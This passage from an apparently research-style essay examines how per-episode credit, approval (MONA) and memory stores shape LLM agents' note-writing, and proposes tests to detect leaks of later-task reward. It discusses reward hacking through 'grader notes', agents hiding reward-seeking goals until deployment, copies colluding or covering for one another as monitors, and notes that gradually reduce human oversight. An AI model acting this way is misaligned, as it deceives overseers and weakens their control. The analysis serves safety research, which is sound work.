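Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It trains $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy at each step. When a learner cooperates, it raises the reward of the next learner to arrive in that copy, which competes with it in the selection step. Its own reward no longer reflects its earlier action.

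Swapping brought cooperation close to the level of plain training in both unit tests. The main exception was small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and $T = 1$, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With Q-learning, no run ended in majority cooperation. Swapping failed in the news recommender, where it slowed learning without an outer loop and barely changed the shift with one. The team attributes the failure to the copies drifting apart, so the best behaviour in one is no longer the best in the next.

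The equivalent for notes is to let each agent read stores that other agents wrote. The recommender's failure suggests doing this only among agents that work on copies of the same project, since notes about one repository help little in another. The agents also need separate parameters, because if sixteen parallel attempts all come from one model, that model still benefits from its own notes when the attempts exchange stores.

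### No published result for language models

Nobody appears to have published results from these unit tests on a language model. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a forum post by one of the tests' inventors, suggests either describing the game in a prompt or fine-tuning the model on it with a discount of 0. The inventor prefers fine-tuning because the test evaluates learning algorithms, not finished models, and would treat a failure there as fairly strong evidence of a dangerous system. A pretrained model might also cooperate because it imitates the far-sighted people in its training text. One commenter called that a central obstacle, and the inventor replied by suggesting tests far from the training data, perhaps in an invented language. The model might also recognize the game, since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data.

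A developer can still use the idea to check training code in minutes. The developer replaces the language model with a policy that has one parameter, the probability of writing a note. Writing a note lowers reward by 0.02 in the current task and raises it by 0.30 in the next. The developer then trains this policy with the real training code, including any step that selects among runs. Under per-episode credit, the policy should learn to write less. If it learns to write more, the code contains a route from later payoff to memory writing. This check doesn't test the approver or the people running the project.

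### Value estimates and baselines

The earlier warning about critics has a common practical cause. When a run stops early, for instance at a step limit, training code usually adds the critic's forecast of the missing reward:

$$\text{target} = R_A + \gamma V(M_{\text{end}})$$

Here $V(M_{\text{end}})$ is the critic's value for the state at the end of A, including the memory store. The target should include this value if A was interrupted but must omit it if A is over. Code written for one long run may include it by mistake, treating the run as unfinished because the store persists. If the critic has learned what B earns after each kind of note, then at $\gamma = 1$ the notes get the same credit as under full cross-task credit. A developer can detect this by logging the target at the last step of every task, where it should equal that task's reward, and by changing only the store's final contents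 and checking whether the credit for any write token changes.

A baseline that ignores inherited memory doesn't correct for the higher scores of attempts that start with a good store. If the agent's current version produces every attempt and each update uses ordinary policy gradients, this adds mostly noise. The agent decides whether to write after it receives the store, so the boost from a good store is as likely to go to attempts that write as to similar attempts that don't.

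The noise becomes a bias when training pools runs from different versions of the agent. Suppose half the runs in the log come from an older version that writes a useful note in 90 percent of tasks, and half come from a newer version that does so in 10 percent. Each version reads its own notes. The reward for each task is 0.50, plus 0.30 if the agent inherited a useful note, minus 0.02 if it writes one.

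| Logged runs | Average reward when writing | Average reward when not writing | Apparent effect of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.726 | 0.554 | +0.172 |
| Inherited a useful note | 0.78 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| Inherited none | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.02 |

Within a task, writing to memory always lowers reward by 0.02. In the pooled log, it seems to raise reward by 0.17, because the version of the agent that writes more also inherits more memory. This correlation misled Q-learning. Computing a separate baseline for each starting store removes it. Recomputing old advantages with these baselines also tests for the problem. If the average credit for write tokens changes sign, later payoff was influencing that credit.

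### Choosing among runs by later scores

Developers save several checkpoints, or try several learning rates, and keep whichever does best. Population-based training automates this manual selection. For a memory agent, the natural score for this choice covers several sessions, especially when validation scores can rise and then collapse, as in Memory-R2. But a checkpoint that happens to write more grader notes will get a higher multi-session score, so the developer will tend to keep it.

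Developers also revise the setup between training runs. They might see that approval-trained agents do worse in B, reword the approver's questions, train again and keep the wording that helped. This works like the outer loop of Krueger and colleagues, except that each round takes weeks and a person carries the better version forward.

Selection conveys little information. Choosing one of eight runs conveys at most three bits, and ten such rounds at most thirty, whereas cross-task credit provides a signal with every note. Thirty bits are too few to teach an agent the details of a particular grader, but more than enough to favour agents that already tend to write about graders.

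The simplest detection method is to choose the checkpoint again using a rule that doesn't depend on later-task results. A developer can fix the checkpoint in advance, or choose it by current-task reward and approval, and compare how that agent and the originally chosen one write memory. A log of every choice and the score behind it helps show how many rounds of selection have taken place. Developers who need later-task results to measure capability can report them once at the end, or let one team see them while another tunes the training.

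### Approvers refitted to outcomes

An approver's scores may predict later success poorly, so it is tempting to refit them to what happened. The proof that MONA with ideal approval finds the best policy for the environment's reward shows where this leads. Farquhar and colleagues define ideal approval as the value of the next state under an optimal policy, $v_{\pi^*}(s_{i+1})$. The myopic agent then maximizes

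$$r^I(s, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[v_{\pi^*}(s_{i+1})\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation, which ordinary reinforcement learning solves to find the best long-run behaviour. An approver that predicts later reward perfectly is a critic whose value estimates include reward from later tasks.

A partial refit can be enough to bring the hack back. In the running example, the overseer gives the useful note an approval score of 0.10 and the grader note a score of 0, while their gains in B are 0.30 and 0.45. If the developer moves each score a fraction $x$ of the way toward the observed gain, the scores become $0.10 + 0.20x$ and $0.45x$. The grader note scores higher than the useful one once $x$ passes 0.4, and at $x = 0.5$ the scores are 0.225 and 0.20.

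Refitting the approver to something other than reward, such as the labelled examples of behaviour that Heath used, avoids this problem. To detect whether payoff is influencing the approver, a developer can keep every version of it and have each score the same fixed set of notes, including some planted grader notes. If refitting on outcomes raises the planted notes' scores relative to the others, payoff has influenced the approver. An agent whose notes corrupt the approver could cause a similar rise, so the approver should score this set without seeing the agent's store.

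### Note stores that rank entries by success

Some systems let later reward act on the notes themselves. Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemQ*, keep the language model frozen and attach a value $Q(m)$ to each note $m$. When an agent starts a task, the system picks notes by a mix of similarity to the task and value. Afterwards, a language model distils the run into a new note $m_{\text{new}}$, and the system compares each note the agent had read with the outcome:

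$$\delta = R + \gamma\,Q(m_{\text{new}}) - Q(m)$$

A positive $\delta$ raises the note's value. The term $\gamma\,Q(m_{\text{new}})$ rewards a note for leading to another good note, so by design it carries value across the task boundary. MemQ also records which notes the agent had read when each note was created, and passes the error back along that chain with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^d$ at $d$ links. At $\gamma = \lambda = 0.5$, a note one link back gets a quarter of the adjustment and a note two links back gets a sixteenth.

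Setting $\gamma = 0$ here does not give per-episode credit. It removes the bootstrap and the chain, but $R$ still comes from the task that read the note, which is later than the task that wrote it. Liao and colleagues compared both partial versions with the full method on new tasks:

| Benchmark | Loss with $\gamma = 0$ | Loss with $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 5.7 points | 8.6 points |
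| BFCL (function calling) | 2.4 points | 4.4 points |
| DSBench (data science) | 3.7 points | 4.9 points |

Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes only the chain, yet it lowered performance more than removing both the chain and the bootstrap. Either the bootstrap does harm without the chain, or some of these differences are noise. Averaged over five benchmarks, the full method succeeded on 56.2 percent of new tasks, compared with 53.2 percent for an earlier system that uses only the $R$ part and 48.5 percent with no memory.

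The writer's weights never change, but later reward still affects what the agent writes. Agents read the notes that earned the most reward, and those notes shape the run. The system then distils the run into a new note, which starts with the average value of the notes the agent read. This process selects notes much as population-based training selects learners. In the running example, the grader note would rise to the top of the store and its descendants would start near the top. Liao and colleagues also select among whole stores, keeping the one from the training round with the highest success rate.

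*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also changes a frozen model's behaviour through a store, but its rule is closer to per-episode credit. The store records each situation, the action taken and the return that followed in the same episode. When a similar situation comes up, the system averages the stored returns for each action and shifts the model's probabilities toward actions that did better than average. On WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, the average success rate was about 47 percent, compared with 41 percent for an agent that kept its old transcripts in its context.

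An entry for "saved a note" would thus include only the reward from the task in which the agent saved the note. The correlation can still affect the entries, because the averages behave like those in Q-learning. If the stored description of a situation omits the contents of memory, runs that started with good notes inflate the value of whatever the agent did in them, including writing more notes.

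Plain text in memory can have a similar effect even with no values attached. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents whose memory of past actions and outcomes feeds into their next decisions. Each time breaking a rule leads to a better outcome, the record gives the agent evidence against its initial tendency to follow the rule, and it drifts toward whatever was rewarded. A memory store that lists task scores beside notes gives an agent the same kind of record. To check for this, a developer can run the same agent with the scores removed and the ranking switched off, so that notes are chosen by similarity alone, and compare the notes it writes with those it writes under the usual setup.

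### Training copies whose notes reach nobody

Checking routes one at a time misses any that nobody has thought of. A broader test is to train copies of the agent that differ only in whether their notes ever reach a later task. If the approver scores all the copies' notes in the same way when they are written, any lasting difference in what the copies write must come from something that happens afterwards. The procedure below extends the logic of context swapping, and no published study appears to have run it on memory agents.

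1. Start every copy from the same model and train several per condition with different random seeds.
2. In the "kept" condition, the agent's notes go into the store that its own later tasks read.
3. In the "discarded" condition, the approver scores each note and the developer then deletes it. Later tasks read notes that a frozen copy of the starting model wrote, so the agent still practises reading.
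4. In the "handed over" condition, two separately trained agents work on copies of the same project and read each other's notes.
5. The approver judges every note against the same reference store in all conditions. Otherwise it would mark down repeated notes only where the agent's own notes survive.
6. Everything else runs as it would in real training, including checkpoint selection, refits of the approver and any ranking of notes.
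7. At regular intervals, each copy writes notes for one fixed set of task records that it never trained on, starting from the same store. Raters who don't know the condition classify the notes.
8. A control condition adds full cross-task credit on purpose. If the control doesn't differ from the discarded condition, the test is too weak to find anything.

The handed-over condition helps to locate the route. If only the kept agents differ from the discarded ones, later payoff probably affects memory writing through the agent's own later scores, as with a critic, a pooled baseline or a selected checkpoint. If the handed-over agents differ as well, the cause is more likely to be something that doesn't depend on whose notes they are. For example, the approver may have been refitted to everyone's outcomes, or training on B's reward may have taught an agent to exploit grader notes and, through the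 shared parameters, to write them.

### A worked case with noise

Suppose a developer trains eight copies per condition and has each write 400 notes for the fixed set of records. The measure, chosen beforehand, is the share of grader notes. Among copies trained the same way, this share has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between two conditions' averages then has a standard error of $3\sqrt{2/8} = 1.5$ points.

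| Condition | Grader notes | Gap from discarded | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 5.0% | | |
| Handed over | 5.5% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Kept | 9.0% | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Cross-task credit control | 31.0% | 26.0 | 17 |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the kept condition's about 2 percent of the time. The handed-over agents look like the discarded ones, so the developer suspects a route through the agent's own scores. If the share returns to about 5 percent when the kept condition is repeated with a fixed final checkpoint, choosing checkpoints by multi-session score was the cause.

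With one copy per condition, the same numbers would be misleading. If we count only the randomness in 400 notes, the gap between 9 and 5 percent has a standard error of 1.8 points and looks convincing. Including the variation between training runs raises the standard error to 4.2 points, more than the gap itself. Collecting ten times as many notes from each copy would only reduce the standard deviation between copies from 3 points to about 2.7, so the money is better spent on more copies.

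With eight copies per condition, the test would detect a gap of about 4.5 points four times out of five. Detecting a gap of 1 point as reliably would take about 140 copies per condition, which few developers could afford with a large model. Finding no difference therefore means that the effect of any indirect route is too small for the test to detect reliably, and a small effect can still add up over a training run longer than the test.

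### What the comparison can't detect

The comparison can't detect the influence of payoff from before it began. If someone built the approver's questions from notes that had earned high rewards, all the copies train on the same contaminated score and write the same contaminated notes. Detecting this requires checking who wrote the questions and what results they had seen. The comparison can also easily miss slow routes, since a developer who rewrites the approver twice a year probably won't do so during a two-week test.

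A difference between the two sets of notes can also be harmless. For example, agents that read their own notes may learn which abbreviations they understand and write more tersely. To test whether a difference follows payoff, the developer can give both sets to a frozen reader and compare the measured reward it earns in B. If the kept agents' notes earn more reward but the work is no better on hidden tests, the indirect route is teaching agents to hack.

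Finally, identical notes in every condition show that training isn't passing later payoff back to the writer, but they don't explain why the agent writes what it does. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post, points out that a myopic training goal doesn't ensure myopic computation or behaviour, because the model may not adopt the goal it was trained on. An agent that already cared about later tasks when training began would write notes for them whether or not anyone kept the notes.

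## What the restricted signal does to an agent's goals

A developer who withholds cross-task credit might make any of three claims about the result, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it describes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't reward planning across tasks | The update rule | Reading the training code and checking for indirect routes |
| The agent doesn't plan across tasks | Its reasoning and behaviour | Observing it in many situations, including ones unlike training |
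| The agent doesn't care about later tasks | Its goals | Giving it chances to help later tasks at a cost, when it has no reason to pretend |

Per-episode credit, approval and immediate tests directly support only claims about what training rewards. MONA's theorem, for example, covers what the reward gives an agent reason to influence. Lindner agreed when Filan asked whether the method was mostly about outer alignment, which concerns bad behaviour that training rewards. Inner alignment concerns a model that wants something bad from the start, behaves as expected in training and is never rewarded for the bad goal.

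In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger call an agent time-limited myopic if its time discount rate is zero. Their example is an agent that imitates a human and never imitates badly now to make imitation easier later. This definition concerns the agent's preferences, and an agent trained with $g = 0$ could still have preferences about outcomes years ahead.

An agent can also plan for later tasks without caring how they turn out. A contractor paid to write a handover document can think hard about the next team's needs without minding how the team fares. An agent could likewise plan for task B only because the approver rewards that planning in task A. Conversely, an agent could care strongly about later tasks and do nothing for them because it expects training to change its goals if it reveals those goals.

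### Why withholding the credit should help

The case for the restriction builds on Carlsmith's point that training penalizes a beyond-episode goal whenever pursuing it reduces the model's reward within the episode. He imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century. The model would lose reward even if the letter were the better way to get the problem solved eventually.

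The same applies when nobody approves of notes and an agent writes the useful note because it cares about B. Per-episode credit weakens whatever motive led the agent to write the note, and full cross-task credit strengthens it.

Long credit horizons might also encourage long-range goals indirectly. Carlsmith tentatively suspects that a model trained on month-long episodes is somewhat more likely to acquire beyond-episode goals than one trained on five-minute episodes, although neither kind of training rewards such goals. The model trained on longer episodes would have more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and would predict them better, and it could use both abilities to pursue a long-range goal. If he is right, passing credit through hundreds of tasks that share a memory store would give an agent that practice.

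Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on AIs that pursue whatever caused training to select them, suggests another benefit. Some of these AIs would pursue reward on the whole episode, while others would pursue only the credit that their current action will receive. The essay proposes that a developer could try to produce the second kind with MONA. That kind might be safer, since seizing power with a single action would be nearly impossible. But separate actions might collude, and Redwood Research considers the arguments that this would be difficult too fragile to be very reassuring.

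The essay also proposes a way to keep such an AI useful. After training, the developer sets approval to zero for real work. Each action's credit then equals the reward for the whole task, so the AI has reason to make every action contribute to it. This wouldn't work for memory writing. A note doesn't increase the reward for the task in which it is written, so an agent that cared only about credit would stop writing notes when the approval stopped. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep approving notes in deployment, or the agent would have to believe that someone was approving them.

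### Long-range goals that training never rewarded

An agent can acquire a beyond-episode goal without any reward for having one. Carlsmith points out that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that learns to solve a problem may have the goal of getting it solved even if that happens after the episode ends. Making the model indifferent to what happens later takes extra work, which developers may not know how to do.

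He describes several ways such a goal could form. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins might learn to want coins over all time, because this goal does as well in training as wanting coins in the current episode. The model might not know that other episodes exist. Alternatively, a model that already understands its training might have goals that keep changing until it settles on an open-ended one, such as learning as much as possible about the universe. Either model could later realize that it should behave well in training to preserve its goal.

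Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, might also give the model long-term goals if they made it try harder to score well. Carlsmith has doubts about this because gradient descent improves a model through tiny changes, and no tiny change to the brain of a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family would make him devoted to the far future. He doesn't rule it out, however, since people have wrongly argued on similar grounds that eyes couldn't evolve.

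Carlsmith notes that a model may not measure time in episodes or in calendar time, and that unfamiliar memory processes could widen the gap between its sense of time and these measures. An agent that begins each session by reading a progress log and ends by updating it may have little reason to treat the end of a task as the end of the project, even though the developer's reward stops there.

Carlsmith's main reply is adversarial training. The developer offers the coin-seeking model a chance to give up coins now for more coins later and penalizes it for accepting. A developer of memory agents could build tasks in which writing a note would help B but lower the agent's reward and earn no approval, so that per-episode credit penalizes any agent that writes it. This works best before the model understands its situation, because a model that does could refuse the trade to keep its long-range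 goal. Even before that point, the outcome depends on how thorough the training is and how much lost reward goes uncorrected, and a note that lowers reward by only 0.02 is harder to detect.

### Approval still rewards thinking about later tasks

An agent trained on approval scores better if it can work out what later tasks will need, which creates a problem that plain per-episode credit doesn't. Carlsmith discusses a close parallel, in which a company rewards a model in the short term for actions that seem likely to raise profits over the next year. The model might learn to please its evaluators, but if they judge well and are hard to manipulate, a model that aims directly at profit would score as well or better because it spends no effort thinking about them.

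*Scheming AIs* classifies that second outcome as a beyond-episode goal, a term it defines in the section "Two concepts of an episode". That section concedes that it would be natural to say training pushes the model toward the goal. The goal still counts as beyond-episode because it extends to outcomes after the period in which events can affect the training update.

The running example shows what approval can and can't discourage. Suppose three agents differ only in their goals. The overseer gives the grader note no approval if the overseer sees through it, and 0.12 if the note's careful wording is convincing. The useful note gets 0.10 either way, and writing any note carries a penalty of 0.02.

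| What the agent wants | Note and credit, discerning overseer | Note and credit, fooled overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Useful, +0.08 | Grader, +0.10 |
| Good work in later tasks | Useful, +0.08 | Useful, +0.08 |
| High reward in later tasks | Grader, −0.02 | Grader, +0.10 |

A discerning overseer discourages an agent that wants high reward in later tasks, but treats an agent that wants good work in later tasks exactly the same as one that wants approval. A fooled overseer favours the agent that wants later reward over the one that wants good work. In both cases, training removes concern for later tasks only when it leads the agent to write notes the overseer dislikes.

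Carlsmith adds that an overseer's predictions are noisier than real outcomes, which makes it harder to tell which long-range goal training is instilling. An evaluator may see that a model's actions will probably make the company successful in three years but miss the harm those actions will do to others. The approver of a note could likewise give the same score to an agent that wants the repository to work well and one that wants people to depend on it for work on the repository. Carlsmith concludes that training for long-term goals makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, whether developers use long episodes or short ones with far-sighted evaluation.

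A developer can still limit how far ahead the approver looks. In Carlsmith's account, when training uses judgements of long-term value, the range of those judgements sets how far ahead training directs the model to think. An approver that considers only the next few bug fixes in the same repository gives the agent less reason to think about next year than one that considers the project's future. Immediate tests of accuracy give the agent even less reason to think ahead, because it can learn to preserve what happened in A, as a fill-in-the-blank test requires, without considering B at all.

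### Ngo's objection to myopic training

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that training an AI on short-term rewards may offer little protection if those rewards come from judgements about long-term results. Filan raised one of Ngo's examples with Lindner, in which an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time and a person scores each paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. The person might imagine a book full of pro-AI propaganda and like it, perhaps because it would sell well. The first paragraph would then earn a high score for starting a plan the person ought to reject, so reward hacking can occur through the person's predictions alone.

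Lindner accepted that a manipulative plan could be optimal under MONA. But he thought training was unlikely to find it, because training moves a model step by step according to local incentives, and the example starts with a model that already has the plan. Filan replied with a story in which local incentives are enough to produce manipulation. An AI that makes chemicals stumbles on one that leaves people slightly woozy and content. The overseer imagines approving of it later and so approves of it now, which encourages the AI to make the next one a little stronger. Lindner had no argument against this story. He said that the reward for outcomes was leaking into the approval here, and that designing approval to avoid this remained a central question for the method.

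Notes in a memory store could reduce human oversight through similar small steps. A first note might advise its reader to check the store before asking an engineer, and the overseer might approve it because they expect the project to run with fewer interruptions. The next note might advise asking only about major changes. No single note looks like an attempt to reduce oversight, and training can reinforce each step even if the agent has no plan.

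Ngo's broader point, which *Non-myopia stories* also credits to him, is that an objective can be non-myopic implicitly. This can be made exact. Let $M(s, a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, where $s'$ is the state that follows. Define an ordinary reward

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

An agent that maximizes the discounted sum of this reward over all its tasks ranks actions just as $M$ does. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, task B is the last one, and the best note available at the end of B would get an approval of 0.10. The useful note in A has an approval of 0.10, so its converted reward is $0.10 - 0.10 = 0$. The grader note has an approval of 0, so its converted reward is $-0.10$. Adding the 0.10 that the agent can still earn in B gives totals of 0.10 and 0, which are the original approval scores. A far-sighted agent trained on the converted reward would therefore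 prefer the same notes as a myopic agent trained on approval, and planning ahead helps the myopic agent choose well whenever it helps the far-sighted one.

This undermines any argument that the short horizon is safe in itself. But it doesn't show that approval is as risky as cross-task credit, because the converted reward doesn't include B's measured reward. Approval misleads the agent only where the overseer makes a mistake in advance, whereas cross-task credit rewards any trick that fools the grader, including tricks nobody has thought of.

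Ngo answers that an overseer able to train a highly capable agent must predict consequences in detail, and can then be manipulated through those predictions. How much this matters for memory depends on the note. An overseer can check a test command against the record of A without predicting anything, but judging a strategy for redesigning the whole codebase requires prediction, because almost all of the strategy's value lies in what happens later.

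### Agents that want reward from other tasks

If training produces an agent that simply wants reward, it might want reward only in the current episode, or also for later tasks and for other copies of itself. The second kind of agent is probably more dangerous because it has something to gain from hiding its motives until deployment and from cooperating with copies that work on other tasks.

If every training task is separate, the two agents behave identically and training can't favour either. With persistent memory, an agent in task A can affect the reward in task B. The agent that wants reward from both tasks gives up 0.02 in A to leave the grader note that adds 0.45 in B, while the agent that wants reward only in A leaves no note. Per-episode credit counts the loss in A but not the gain in B, so it favours the narrower goal. Training on tasks with a shared memory store could therefore discourage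 the wider goal more than training on isolated tasks, as long as no credit passes between tasks.

Masking the write tokens loses much of this advantage, because any penalty then falls only on the unmasked tokens around the note, such as the reasoning that led the agent to write it. A developer who uses a mask to preserve the agent's habit of writing notes also preserves its motives for writing them.

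An agent that wants reward from later tasks may also learn to leave the grader note out during training so that its goal survives until deployment. Redwood Research warns that selecting against visible reward-seeking can leave a model that would sacrifice reward for a more durable aim, such as continuing to influence how the AI behaves. A memory store would be an obvious tool for such a model, because text in the store can influence later behaviour without changing the weights.

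The scope of the goal also affects which models can safely approve notes. Redwood Research expects a model that seeks reward only in its own episode to be a fairly honest monitor of its own copies, since it gains nothing by covering for them. This would no longer hold once a copy's misbehaviour was too subtle for developers to catch, or once the copy could persuade the monitor not to report it. A model that also sought reward for its copies might approve their grader notes. A developer who doesn't know which kind of model training has produced has good reason to use a different model to approve notes.

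It isn't clear which kind of goal is more likely. Reasoning about other tasks takes effort that brings no reward in the current one, which favours the narrower goal. But the text a model learns from usually describes an AI as one named system rather than a separate being in each conversation, so the model may start out identifying with all its copies. The two goals are also similar enough that a small change could turn either into the other, and an agent's notes might cause that change after training ends.

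### How a goal can persist in the store

Restricting credit affects a memory agent's weights, but its behaviour also depends on its memory store. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that a new belief can change what an agent does even if its values stay the same. For example, a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some AI systems are people and save that as a note. In later sessions, it would then apply the same values very differently, with no retraining. The post's evidence from chatbots is anecdotal, but it points out that researchers could already test the idea with simple memory systems in text-based environments.

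Stored notes can lead an agent through a long plan even if it pursues only the current task in each session. In session A, the agent writes a list of steps because the approver likes clear plans. In session B, it follows the next step because following notes has earned reward in the past. The progress log that Anthropic recommends is meant to work this way. An agent that uses such a log plans across tasks by design, so the developer needs to know which plans are in the store.

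Not rewarding memory for its effects on later tasks does not weaken an agent's tendency to act on what it saved, because the reward on each later task still trains it to read its memory. If one session saves a harmful aim, for whatever reason, later sessions may act on it.

Training updates can also change a goal in the agent's weights, but they don't edit one in its memory store. When per-episode credit penalizes a note, the agent becomes less likely to write similar ones, but the existing note remains. *Non-myopia stories* makes a related point about models outside training. Training selects against trades that lower short-term reward, but once training ends, a deployed agent can give up some performance to leave instructions for its successors without any update discouraging it.

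A harmful note that persists is a more serious problem if agents also copy it. Suppose each session has a 10 percent chance of deleting the note. After 50 sessions, it has about a 0.5 percent chance of surviving. Now suppose agents also copy the note into another project's store in 15 percent of sessions, and the same rates apply to every copy. The expected number of copies then grows by 5 percent per session and reaches about 11 after 50 sessions. The note spreads because agents copy it more often than they delete it, even though no agent is rewarded for writing it.

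### An experiment that could tell the motives apart

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether language models trained with a short credit horizon act to benefit later sessions. The tests by Krueger and colleagues come closest because they measured sacrifices for a later step, but they used simple learners in toy games.

A direct test could use agents that have finished training under per-episode credit, approval or full cross-task credit. Each agent would do a task in which writing a careful note lowers its reward by 0.05 and helps only a later session. The developer would truthfully tell the agent whether anyone will score the note and whether the memory store will be kept.

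| Someone will score the note | The store will survive | What might explain a careful note |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Habit, approval or concern for later tasks |
| Yes | No | Habit or approval |
| No | Yes | Habit or concern for later tasks |
| No | No | Habit |

Suppose nobody will score an approval-trained agent's notes, and it writes a careful note in 10 percent of runs when the memory store won't survive and in 30 percent when it will. The 20-point difference suggests that the agent acts for later tasks. With 400 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, but a developer would need several separately trained agents to attribute the difference to the credit rule.

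Such a difference wouldn't show that the agent is dangerous, because developers train assistants to be considerate, which includes leaving a good note for whoever comes next. A second stage could let the agent choose between the useful note and the grader note under the same conditions. An agent that chooses the grader note when nobody will score it is more likely to want later reward than good work.

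The developer should also run the test once with an empty store and once with a store the agent has used for hundreds of tasks. The agent's weights are the same in both runs, so the comparison would measure how much of its behaviour comes from accumulated notes.

It is harder to tell whether the agent believes what it hears about scoring and storage. Redwood Research discusses a similar difficulty with what it calls honest tests, in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own reward inside an isolated container to see whether it accepts. The model may suspect that the developers will train against whatever it does. If they do, it may learn to disbelieve the next honest offer, so developers have to keep the results of a test like this one out of training.
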